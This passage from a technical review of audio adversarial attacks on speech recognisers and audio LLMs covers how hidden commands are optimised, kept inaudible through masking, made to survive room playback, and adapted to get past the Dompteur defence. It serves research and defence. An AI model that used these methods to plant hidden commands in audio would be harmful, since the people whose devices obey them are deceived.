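The ratings show that the thresholds improved the sound, but they don't measure the improvement in absolute terms. Listeners tend to spread their ratings across the versions they hear, so a very noisy anchor raises the ratings of the others. Vadillo and Santana add that MUSHRA suits intermediate quality, and that other tests exist for the small impairments that adversarial examples are supposed to have.

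On average, listeners slightly preferred λ = 0 to the looser settings, although only the difference from λ = 40 dB was significant. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), however, was better at λ = 20 dB than at λ = 0. Schönherr and colleagues' measure of audible excess, φ, was better at λ = 0, in line with the listeners' preference. These comparisons did not use the same clips, so they only weakly suggest that φ matches listeners' judgements better than the SNR does.

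Eisenhofer and colleagues used a MUSHRA listening test to show that their defence forces attackers to add audible noise. In a study with 355 participants, they compared adversarial examples made against the defended recogniser with examples made against ordinary Kaldi. They chose clips whose adversarial examples had the highest SNRs, which made their claim harder to prove. Listeners still easily distinguished the examples made against the defended recogniser from both the original recordings and the examples made against ordinary Kaldi.

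### Online tests and soundproof rooms

*On the Exploitability of Audio Machine Learning Pipelines to Surreptitious Adversarial Examples* (2021) argues that Mechanical Turk is a doubtful way to show that a perturbation is imperceptible. Researchers can't easily control how well participants hear or what equipment they use, so the paper recommends testing imperceptibility in a soundproof room with controlled headphones. It used Mechanical Turk only to test whether its clips were plausible, which is a weaker requirement because a recording can sound slightly noisy and still pass as ordinary.

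Bad headphones and a noisy room usually make a faint perturbation harder to hear, so an online test is more convincing when people notice something than when they don't. Qin and colleagues' 66% for the norm-limited attack is safer evidence than their 23% for the masked one, which might have been higher in better conditions. The choice of participants can also matter. Researchers running small studies often recruit people they know, and Ettenhofer and colleagues recruited 25 colleagues and friends.

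### Automatic scores

Listening tests are slow and expensive, so many papers report a score computed from the audio. Researchers built most of these scores to judge telephone calls, audio compression, noise reduction or synthetic voices.

| Score | Needs the original? | What it was built to predict |
|---|---|---|
| PESQ | Yes | Quality of speech after telephone transmission and coding |
| STOI | Yes | How much of noisy or processed speech people understand |
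| ViSQOL | Yes | Quality of speech or general audio after coding and transmission |
| NISQA | No | Overall speech quality, noisiness, coloration, discontinuity and loudness |
| UTMOS | No | Listeners' ratings of synthetic and converted voices |

PESQ lines up the two recordings in time, estimates how loud each would seem to a listener in each frequency band, and turns the differences into a score of up to 4.5. It is the most relevant of the older scores because it penalises audible noise. But it predicts how good the speech sounds, and a listener can notice a faint hiss in a clip that still sounds good. No PESQ value marks the point where people stop hearing a difference.

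STOI measures how closely the rise and fall of the altered speech's level correlates with the original's in each frequency band, over about 0.4 seconds. A steady hiss hardly affects the correlation. Suppose a band has amplitudes of 10, 40 and 20 in three successive frames, and the attacker adds noise with an amplitude of 5. Adding the powers gives amplitudes of about 11.2, 40.3 and 20.6, and their correlation with the original amplitudes is above 0.999. STOI also leaves out the silent parts of the original, where a hiss is easiest to hear.

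Nafez and colleagues scored about four hours of adversarial Polish speech, with perturbations at 27 dB SNR whose energy barely changed over time. The average STOI was 0.97 out of 1, but the average PESQ was only 3.0. They attribute the lower PESQ mainly to hiss in the pauses between words, which they say may be faintly audible. The STOI score supports the claim that people still understand the speech, but it is almost no evidence of whether they notice the noise.

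ViSQOL compares small patches of the two recordings' spectrograms, which show the energy at each frequency over time. It has one version for speech and another for general audio. The general version is useful for attacks hidden in songs, because PESQ and STOI assume speech. *Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs* (2026) therefore calls those two scores less informative for its music clips. Its attacks target models that take audio as input, and they are meant to survive compression.

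For speech, that paper reports a PESQ of about 1.7 and a STOI of about 0.90 at one perturbation size. At half that size, the scores are about 2.6 and 0.95, which the paper describes as approaching transparent quality, meaning that listeners would hear almost no difference. Nafez and colleagues call a higher PESQ of 3.0 only "fair-to-good" and expect some audible hiss. Without a listening test, these descriptions are mostly subjective.

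None of these scores measures whether a listener can make out the hidden command. A perturbation that sounds like a faint whisper of the target sentence could get the same score as meaningless noise.

### Learned scores and deliberate attacks

NISQA and UTMOS are neural networks trained on people's ratings. They score a clip without comparing it with the original, much like a listener who hears only the altered clip. A poor original gets a low score even without an attack, so researchers have to report the score for clean audio too. *Whispering Under the Eaves* (2025), which alters speech to protect it from automatic transcription, reports both. Its clips had better NISQA scores than those of two earlier methods but stayed below the clean average of 3.99.

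Neural networks also have the same weakness as the recognisers. Huang and Toda (2026), in *Attacking UTMOS*, took 30 clean LibriSpeech recordings and tried to make them sound worse without lowering their UTMOS score. They minimised

−(change in the audio) + λ · (change in the UTMOS score),

where λ is a weight unrelated to Schönherr and colleagues' allowance, and the L2 norm measures the change in the audio. The search ran for 50 steps.

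In one run on the waveform, the first step added strong white noise, and both PESQ and UTMOS fell sharply. Later steps adjusted the noise until UTMOS recovered, while PESQ stayed low. Random noise lowered both scores, so UTMOS overrates noisy audio only when someone has adjusted the noise to raise the score.

A learned quality score is safer for judging a finished attack than for guiding one, but it may be unreliable even for judging because its training data contained no adversarial noise.

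Huang and Toda also tried the reverse, lowering the score while keeping the quality high, and found it much harder. *On the robustness of non-intrusive speech quality model by adversarial examples* (2022) had reported that small perturbations could change the output of another learned quality model. Training that model on adversarial examples cut the change in its scores by more than half.

### How well metrics agree with listeners

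To check a metric, researchers compare its values with people's ratings of the same clips. Liu and colleagues did this in 2025 with 200 volunteers and 18,000 pairs of original and altered music clips. At least five people rated the similarity of each pair. In a second test, listeners heard an original and two altered versions and chose the more similar one. These are the rank correlations with the choices in the second test:

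| Metric | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| SNR | 0.26 |
| Log-spectral distance | 0.32 |
| PEMO-Q, a model of hearing | 0.31 |
| CDPAM, NOMAD and SESQA, learned speech metrics | 0.21–0.27 |
| Fréchet audio distance, four versions | 0.33–0.44 |

The Fréchet audio distance compares features from a pretrained network, and its best version used a network trained on music. Its correlation with the direct ratings fell to 0.35, and the SNR's fell to 0.18. Two models that Liu and colleagues trained on this kind of data did better, at 0.55 and 0.65.

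However, none of these clips contained optimised perturbations. The speed changes also put the SNR at a particular disadvantage, because it requires the two signals to line up sample by sample.

The SNR reflects perceived quality better within one kind of noise than across different kinds of perturbation. In a listening study for *Parrot-Trained Adversarial Examples* (2023), an attack on speaker recognition, people's ratings of speech with added noise improved steadily as the SNR rose.

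In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Speech Translation Systems through Targeted Adversarial Attacks* (2025), 20 people rated speech with adversarial perturbations and speech with random noise. At the same strength, they consistently rated the adversarial perturbations better, especially when the perturbations were strong. A metric that measures only strength can't predict that preference, and a metric's correlation with listener ratings on random noise may not hold for an attack.

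The evidence for PESQ is limited. *AS2T* (2022), an attack on speaker recognition, reports that PESQ agrees with human perception "to some extent". Its 77 participants heard pairs of voices and said whether the same person was speaking. At the smallest of four perturbation sizes, 42.1% said yes, close to the 45.2% for unaltered pairs, and PESQ fell as the perturbation grew. But the SNR falls in the same way, so this doesn't favour PESQ over simpler measures. The participants also weren't asked how noisy the clips were.

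Huang and Toda measured PESQ on clips produced by actual optimisation. They needed a stand-in for listeners during the experiments, and chose PESQ because another neural network might have had the same weakness as UTMOS. But they do not regard it as a substitute for human perception. They used it to screen the clips, then tested representative ones with listeners.

This kind of screening only has to separate good speech from badly damaged speech. Ranking two barely audible perturbations is harder, so a score that works for screening may fail at it. The attack also targeted a quality model, so its noise may differ from the noise that makes a recogniser output a chosen sentence.

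Research on audio compression shows that the match between automatic scores and listeners' ratings depends on the material and the statistic used. *Evaluating Objective Speech Quality Metrics for Neural Audio Codecs* (2025) compared automatic scores with MUSHRA ratings from 11 people for speech compressed by neural networks. It gives two correlation figures for each score, which were 0.85 and 0.59 for the speech version of ViSQOL and 0.69 and 0.45 for the general version. In an article published by the University of the Basque Country, Vadillo says that different types of audio will probably need different metrics.

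## What comparisons between published attacks show

Papers on audio adversarial examples differ in the recogniser, recordings, target sentences and distortion measure they use. The table lists the main targeted attacks that alter one recording at a time and feed it to the recogniser as a file.

| Attack | Recogniser | Attack loss | Distortion control | Success criterion and rate | Reported distortion |
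|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner, first step | DeepSpeech | CTC | Squared L2 norm, falling cap on the peak | Exact match, 100% | −31 dB, peak to peak |
| Carlini and Wagner, second step | DeepSpeech | Margin | Same | Exact match under greedy decoding | −38 dB, peak to peak |
| Yuan and colleagues | Kaldi (ASpIRE model) | Pdf-id matching | Cap on each sample | Share of command words, 100% | 14–18.6 dB SNR |
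| Schönherr and colleagues | Kaldi (*Wall Street Journal* model) | Cross-entropy on sound states | Gradient scaling by hearing thresholds | Exact match, 91–98% | 17.9–21.8 dB SNR |
| Qin and colleagues | Lingvo | Token cross-entropy | Max-norm limit, then masking penalty | Exact match, 100% | Listening tests only |
| Szurley and Kolter | DeepSpeech | CTC | Noise power weighted by the masking threshold | Exact match, 100% | 24.1 dB SNR |
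| Liu and colleagues (2019) | DeepSpeech | CTC, extra weight on wrong letters | Mean square and total variation | All 100 clips | −46.9 dB; 31.9 dB SNR |
| Olivier and Raj | Whisper, English-only | Token cross-entropy, first token doubled | Shrinking max-norm limit | Target text above 30 dB SNR, 60 of 68 | 38.7–41.3 dB SNR |
| Ettenhofer and colleagues, masked version | SpeechBrain model | The model's own loss | Masking penalty | Exact match at some step, 95.5% | 7.1 dB SNR |

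Too much else differs between the rows for the last column to rank the attacks. Some figures compare peaks and others compare power. Olivier and Raj aimed every attack at one short sentence, while Yuan and colleagues' longest command ran to 387 frames. The carriers range from quiet audiobooks to rock songs. A word graph also limits what Kaldi can output, and Whisper has no equivalent constraint.

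The attacks also use different stopping rules. Schönherr and colleagues checked the transcript every 100 steps and stopped at the first exact match, whereas Carlini and Wagner kept shrinking the perturbation after each success.

Averages that leave out failed attacks can also mislead. Suppose half the clips in a test need noise as loud as 15 dB SNR to fool the recogniser, and the other half need only 30 dB. An attack that succeeds on every clip averages 22.5 dB, while one that succeeds only on the easier half averages 30 dB and looks quieter.

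The step size can matter more than the loss. Eisenhofer and colleagues attacked an ordinary Kaldi model at four step sizes, using the same 50 recordings and the same target each time. The attack succeeded on all 50 recordings with both the smallest and the largest step size, but the average segmental SNR was 5.8 dB with the smallest and −13.7 dB with the largest. This 19.5 dB gap is much wider than the 7 dB gap between Carlini and Wagner's two losses.

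### Hearing thresholds and total noise on Kaldi

Schönherr and colleagues compared the SNR of their successful examples with that of Yuan and colleagues' CommanderSong attack. A lower allowance λ means stricter hearing thresholds.

| Attack | Average SNR |
|---|---|
| CommanderSong | 15.32 dB |
| No thresholds | 15.88 dB |
| λ = 40 dB | 17.93 dB |
| λ = 20 dB | 21.76 dB |
| λ = 0 | 19.38 dB |

The first two rows are effectively equal, and the two attacks used different models and recordings, so the differences within Schönherr and colleagues' results are more informative. Thresholds with λ = 20 dB cut the noise power to about a quarter of its level without them.

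Setting λ to zero restricts where each step may add noise, but it doesn't limit the total noise added over all the steps. Because the attack can use fewer frequencies, it progresses more slowly towards the target and may need 500 or 1,000 steps. If noise power grew in proportion to the number of steps, the 2.4 dB difference between λ = 20 dB and λ = 0 would correspond to 1.7 times as many steps.

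The SNR also counts noise that the speech masks, so it doesn't contradict the listeners' slight preference for λ = 0.

Eisenhofer and colleagues later repeated the comparison under more controlled conditions, with one Kaldi model, one target and the same 50 recordings. They tried four step sizes and kept the quietest successful example for each recording. Without thresholds, the attack succeeded on all 50 recordings at an average segmental SNR of 5.8 dB. With thresholds, it succeeded on 37 at 8.7 dB. Part of the 2.9 dB gain may come from leaving the 13 failures out of the average.

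### Averaging the loss over simulated rooms

None of these figures measures whether an example still works when played over the air. A microphone picks up the direct sound from a loudspeaker and then its echoes from the walls. The room impulse response, which describes this pattern, is what the microphone would record if the loudspeaker played a single click. If the response is (1, 0, 0.5), an echo at half strength arrives two samples after the direct sound, and the microphone records the samples (4, 2) as (4, 2, 2, 1). In a real room, thousands of echoes overlap with the sound that follows.

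A perturbation optimised only for the digital file fails when room echoes are added. Qin and colleagues tested Carlini and Wagner's attack and their own masking-based attack in simulated rooms, and neither ever produced the target transcription.

The remedy comes from attacks on images, where it is called expectation over transformation. The attacker minimises the average loss over many rooms,

minimise the average over rooms r of loss(r(x + δ), t),

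where r(x + δ) is the adversarial audio as a microphone in room r would record it. Nobody can compute the average over every possible room, so the attack draws one or a few at random for each step. A change that helps in only one room tends to cancel out over thousands of steps, while a change that helps in most of them accumulates.

Making an attack work when the audio is played in different rooms usually makes the perturbation louder. Suppose the recogniser outputs the target phrase once the perturbation's amplitude reaches 2 when it is given the file directly, 3 when the audio is played in one room and 5 in another. An attack on the file can stop at 2, but one that must work in both rooms has to reach 5, which is 8 dB louder.

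Qin and colleagues used 1,000 simulated rooms to optimise their perturbations and 100 others to test them. They first looked for a perturbation that worked in one random room, then loosened the limit on its size and required it to work in eight random rooms at once. In the test rooms, 62.96% of the outputs matched the target exactly, while Lingvo transcribed 31.37% of unaltered sentences perfectly.

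The masking penalty cut the success rate to 49.65% and raised the word error rate (WER) from 14.45% to 22.98%. With the penalty, the attack did not succeed in all eight rooms at any step for 19% of the examples. The paper's wording suggests that the 49.65% excludes these examples, and counting them as failures would lower the success rate to about 40%. Qin and colleagues also say that their examples do not yet work fully over the air.

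### Four versions of one attack

Ettenhofer and colleagues say that results are hard to compare because papers rarely use the same model or set-up, so they ran four versions of one attack on a single end-to-end recogniser from the SpeechBrain toolkit, with 50 LibriSpeech recordings and four target sentences. The baseline is Carlini and Wagner's attack with an L2 norm. A robust version adds simulated rooms, a masked version replaces the norm with a masking penalty, and a combined version does both.

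They optimise everything in one loop from the start, unlike Qin and colleagues. At each step, the robust and combined versions pass eight copies of the audio through eight newly generated rooms. A small neural network generates the room responses quickly enough to use new ones at every step. These versions also add faint random noise and shift each copy slightly in time, so that the attack doesn't depend on where the recogniser's frames begin.

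| | Baseline | Robust | Masked | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack found an example | 94.5% | 71.5% | 95.5% | 76.5% |
| SNR | 22.7 dB | 15.6 dB | 7.1 dB | 3.6 dB |
| WER in simulated rooms | 100% | 36.5% | 100% | 26.4% |
| Listeners called the clip clean | 14% | 2% | 36% | 6% |
| Listeners called it identical to the original | 0% | not asked | 44% | 0% |
| Average quality rank (1 is best) | 2.58 | 3.68 | 1.18 | 2.56 |

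The masked version had 37 times as much noise power as the baseline, yet listeners ranked it far higher. The paper's abstract states that masking improved the SNR, but in its results masking lowered it. This is the clearest published case in which SNR and listeners rank two attacks in opposite orders.

However, when the 25 participants heard two clips and had to pick the original, they chose correctly 80% of the time for both the baseline and the masked version. Unaltered clips scored much higher on the other questions, with 82% called clean and 90% called identical. The survey's audio player also displayed a small waveform of each clip, which may have revealed the larger perturbations.

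Every participant transcribed the original speech correctly. Three heard additional words, and one of them recognised a word in a baseline clip, "please", from the target "Please open the door".

The robust version succeeded less often with longer targets. It found an example for 98% of the recordings when the target was "Please open the door", but for only 48% when it was "Their assumed character changed with their changing opportunities".

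These failures account for most of the WER in simulated rooms. For the short target, the paper reports a WER of 12.46% for the robust version in one place and 10.67% in another, which covers only the examples the attack found. Counting the single failed recording as 100% raises the second figure to the first. If the paper counts failures the same way for the other targets, the examples the attack found had a WER of about 7% to 18% in the robust version and 2% to 10% in the combined one.

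Ettenhofer and colleagues suggest that the combined version had the lower WER because the masking penalty is easier to optimise than the L2 norm. But the combined version also used 16 times as much noise power as the robust version, which could explain the difference by itself.

Nearly all of this gain disappeared when the audio was played through real loudspeakers. In a small office, with the loudspeaker 50 cm from the microphone, the WER was 94.8% for the robust version and 97.4% for the combined one, and none of the transcriptions matched the target. (One table in the paper gives 94.8% for the masked version, but the text and two other tables show that its two columns are swapped.) At 3 m, the robust version's WER was 99%, about the same as for attacks that didn't account for room acoustics.

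The choice of simulated rooms made a large difference. Their reverberation times (how long a sound takes to fade by 60 dB) originally ranged from 0.2 to 0.8 seconds. Narrowing the range to 0.4 to 0.5 seconds lowered the WER for the short target from 95% to 74.8%, and 8.4% of the recordings then matched the target exactly. Two of the 50 examples worked all ten times and accounted for almost half of these matches. The researchers chose the narrower range by testing five ranges in the same office, without measuring the room, so the result is somewhat optimistic.

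Drawing new rooms at every step also worked better than reusing a fixed set. In simulation, the robust version's outputs for the short target were correct 86% of the time with new rooms, 46% to 48% with a fixed set of 128 rooms, and 14% to 18% with a fixed set of 32.

### The price of playback and compression

Several papers report both a fragile and a robust version of the same attack. The difference between the two distortion figures is a fairer measure than either figure alone, because both use the same model and unit.

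| What the example had to survive | Attack | Extra noise |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise at −30 dB | Carlini and Wagner | about 10 dB |
| MP3 compression | Carlini and Wagner | about 15 dB |
| Loudspeaker and microphone | Yuan and colleagues | about 14 dB |
| Simulated rooms, L2 norm | Ettenhofer and colleagues | 7.1 dB |
| Simulated rooms, masking penalty | Ettenhofer and colleagues | 3.5 dB |

The last two rows probably understate the cost, because the robust versions failed on more recordings and the averages cover only the successes.

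Schönherr and colleagues applied MP3 compression to adversarial examples that they had not designed to survive it. Compression garbled the target sentence, which protected the user from the attacker's command, but the recogniser still did not recover the original sentence.

For their loudspeaker tests, Yuan and colleagues did not simulate echoes. They first recorded the noise that their own loudspeaker and microphone added, but examples optimised with it might have worked only on that equipment. Random noise at every step proved general enough for three different loudspeakers. They played two commands in a large meeting room and recorded them with an iPhone 1.5 m away:

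| Loudspeaker | Credit card payment (1.7 dB SNR) | Phone call (1.3 dB SNR) |
|---|---|---|
| JBL portable speaker | 90% | 96% |
| ASUS laptop | 82% | 60% |
| SENMATE broadcast equipment | 72% | 70% |

If they counted success by words, as they did for files, the share of complete commands could be lower.

Yuan and colleagues uploaded an adversarial example for "open the door" to YouTube as a video and played it through a loudspeaker up to half a metre from a phone. The phone's voice input, made by the Chinese company iFLYTEK, still transcribed the command, and did so again when they broadcast the example over FM radio. This suggests that a loud enough example can still work after some compression without being optimised for it, although the evidence is one short command.

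### Imperio: one example for many rooms

*IMPERIO* (Schönherr, Eisenhofer and colleagues, 2020) reports the most systematic loudspeaker tests of a hybrid recogniser. Its attack keeps the forced alignment and state-level cross-entropy of the 2018 attack on Kaldi, but adds a layer before the recogniser that applies a room impulse response. The gradient is backpropagated through this layer to the audio samples, so it accounts for the room's echoes.

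Ten random numbers define each simulated room: its length, width and height, three coordinates each for the loudspeaker and microphone, and the reverberation time. The attack draws a new room every ten steps, for up to 2,000 steps. It stops early if the recogniser transcribes the audio as the target phrase in a separate test room.

The attacker must also decide how much of the echo to simulate. Responses of 512, 1,024 and 8,192 samples cover 32, 64 and 512 ms at 16 kHz. The researchers made 20 examples for each length and played each one five times in a laboratory with adjustable acoustics. The table gives the WER and the number of examples that produced an exact match.

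| Reverberation time | 32 ms simulated | 64 ms simulated | 512 ms simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.42 s | 42.2% (5) | 34.9% (5) | 33.3% (2) |
| 0.51 s | 68.9% (1) | 56.4% (2) | 42.0% (2) |
| 0.65 s | 91.6% (0) | 88.0% (0) | 68.7% (2) |
| Segmental SNR | 7.6 dB | 7.7 dB | 3.2 dB |

Longer responses helped most in the most echoing room. They also took four times as long to compute and required more noise. (The researchers removed examples that exceeded the range of the audio format, so the real totals may be below 20.)

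Hearing thresholds made the examples quieter but much less reliable. In the least echoing setting, the WER with 512 ms responses rose from 33.3% to 69.6%, although two examples still worked. With the two shorter responses, the number of working examples fell from five to zero. The segmental SNR improved by 2.3 to 3.9 dB.

The examples partly worked in rooms that the attacker had never measured. The WER was 40% in a lecture room, 55.3% in a meeting room and 74% in an office, with one or two complete successes in each. One example worked even with the loudspeaker outside the office and the door open. Complete successes were rare, but an attacker can prepare many examples in advance and needs only one to work.

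Schönherr and colleagues conclude that generic rooms work better than rooms adapted to the target, which would mean that an attacker gains nothing by visiting the site. The WER supports this for speech (42.2% against 65.0%) and birdsong, and slightly for music. But across the three kinds of audio, each method produced six complete successes out of 60. The adaptation was also imperfect, because the adapted rooms were at least 3 m high and the real one was about 2.8 m. Ettenhofer and colleagues found the opposite when they narrowed the range of reverberation times. It is therefore still unclear whether knowing the room helps.

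The prefixes in *GhostPrefix* had far higher success rates over the air, but its indoor tests placed the loudspeaker much closer to the microphone.

### Dompteur: removing what people cannot hear

In 2018, Schönherr and colleagues predicted that training a recogniser on MP3 audio would push the attacks into the audible range without stopping them. Eisenhofer and colleagues built a defence called Dompteur on this idea. It computes the masking threshold of the incoming audio, sets every frequency bin at or below that threshold to zero, and discards everything outside 200 to 7,000 Hz. They trained Kaldi on the filtered audio.

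The training matters because an ordinary recogniser uses sound that people cannot hear. When Eisenhofer and colleagues filtered the input of an unmodified Kaldi model, its WER on clean speech rose from 5.90% to 8.74%. Dompteur's WER was 6.10% on filtered speech and 6.33% on unfiltered speech, so it had learned to rely much less on inaudible sound.

The original masking attack produced no working examples against Dompteur, because the filter removes the regions where the attack puts its changes. This is weak evidence of how Dompteur would perform against a determined attacker, who would know about the filter. The researchers therefore wrote an adaptive attack that includes the filter in the gradient and changes only the bins that pass through it. The filter strength in the table is the number of decibels added to the masking threshold.

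| Recogniser and attack | Successes out of 50 | Average segmental SNR |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Kaldi, no masking | 50 | 5.8 dB |
| Ordinary Kaldi, masking | 37 | 8.7 dB |
| Dompteur, strength 0 dB | 50 | 3.4 dB |
| Dompteur, strength 3 dB | 50 | 0.9 dB |
| Dompteur, strength 6 dB | 46 | −4.7 dB |
| Dompteur, strength 9 dB | 27 | −7.1 dB |
| Dompteur, strength 12 dB | 2 | −15.6 dB |
| Dompteur, strength 14 dB | 0 | none |

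At strength 0, the adaptive attack still succeeded every time and needed only 2.4 dB more noise than the unmasked attack on ordinary Kaldi. One reason is that the filter keeps or removes whole bins. In the earlier example of a 70 dB masker at 1 kHz, the threshold was 61.6 dB at that frequency and 34.6 dB at 851 Hz. The filter removes a 30 dB perturbation at 851 Hz, where there is no louder speech. But it has to keep the bin with the masker, so an inaudible 55 dB perturbation in that bin passes through.

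Stronger filtering closes this gap by also removing audible sound. At strength 14, the WER on clean speech rose to 7.83%, compared with 5.55% for the best model with only the frequency limits. Those limits alone did little against the attack, which moved its noise into the remaining frequencies.

The paper's headline figure is that Dompteur forces attackers to add 24.33 dB more noise on average. This is the difference between 8.71 dB for masked attacks on ordinary Kaldi and −15.62 dB for Dompteur at strength 12, but the second number averages only two successful examples. At strength 6, where 46 attacks succeeded, the difference is 13.4 dB, which is much better supported.

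Dompteur makes the masking threshold less useful to an attacker. Against an ordinary recogniser, the attacker can use the threshold to place the perturbation where listeners are unlikely to notice it. Dompteur filters out much of the sound below the threshold before transcription, so an attacker who wants a reliable result has to accept noise that listeners notice. The tests cover one hybrid model, so they don't show how well the filter would work with a recogniser such as Whisper.

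### Comparisons on current recognisers

As of October 2026, there seems to be no benchmark that varies only the targeted loss or only the distortion metric while keeping a current recogniser, the recordings, the targets and the running time fixed. The closest recent comparisons measure untargeted transcription errors, which are easier to cause than a chosen transcript.

*SoundBreak* compares seven attack losses by how much they raise Whisper's WER. It also reports scale-invariant SNR and LPIPS, a learned measure of difference first developed for images (lower means more similar).

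| Attack loss | Rise in WER | LPIPS | Scale-invariant SNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model loss | 97 points | 0.22 | −11.5 dB |
| Loss on the encoder's output | 96 points | 0.08 | −1.8 dB |
| Combined loss | 49 points | 0.14 | −6.2 dB |
| Four other losses | 4–10 points | 0.06–0.07 | −1.0 to 0.6 dB |

The encoder loss did almost as much damage as the language-model loss with about a ninth of the noise. It is a strong counterexample to the claim in *SoundBreak* that recognisers respond mainly to the amount of distortion. The paper bases this claim on the fact that larger rises in WER tend to go with higher LPIPS, but the encoder loss raised the WER about ten times as much as the most effective of the four weakest losses, with an LPIPS barely above theirs. But even its noise had more energy than the original audio, so the ranking may not hold for perturbations that are meant to be quiet.

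*Beyond Waveform Robustness* compares its vocoder-based attack with four attacks that alter the waveform, including projected gradient descent and a muting attack. It builds the examples on the small version of Whisper and tests them on the tiny and large versions, with defences such as adversarial training and input preprocessing. The waveform attacks either did only moderately well without a defence or lost much of their effect with one. In one configuration, the vocoder attack reached a WER of 75.43% while the automatic quality scores stayed close to those of clean audio.

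This comparison favours the new attack for transfer and for resistance to defences, but it can't show which loss is best, because the vocoder attack generates new speech while the others add a perturbation to an existing recording. An empty transcript has a WER of 100%, so a lower average WER for the muting attack may also mean that it emptied some transcripts and left the others unchanged.
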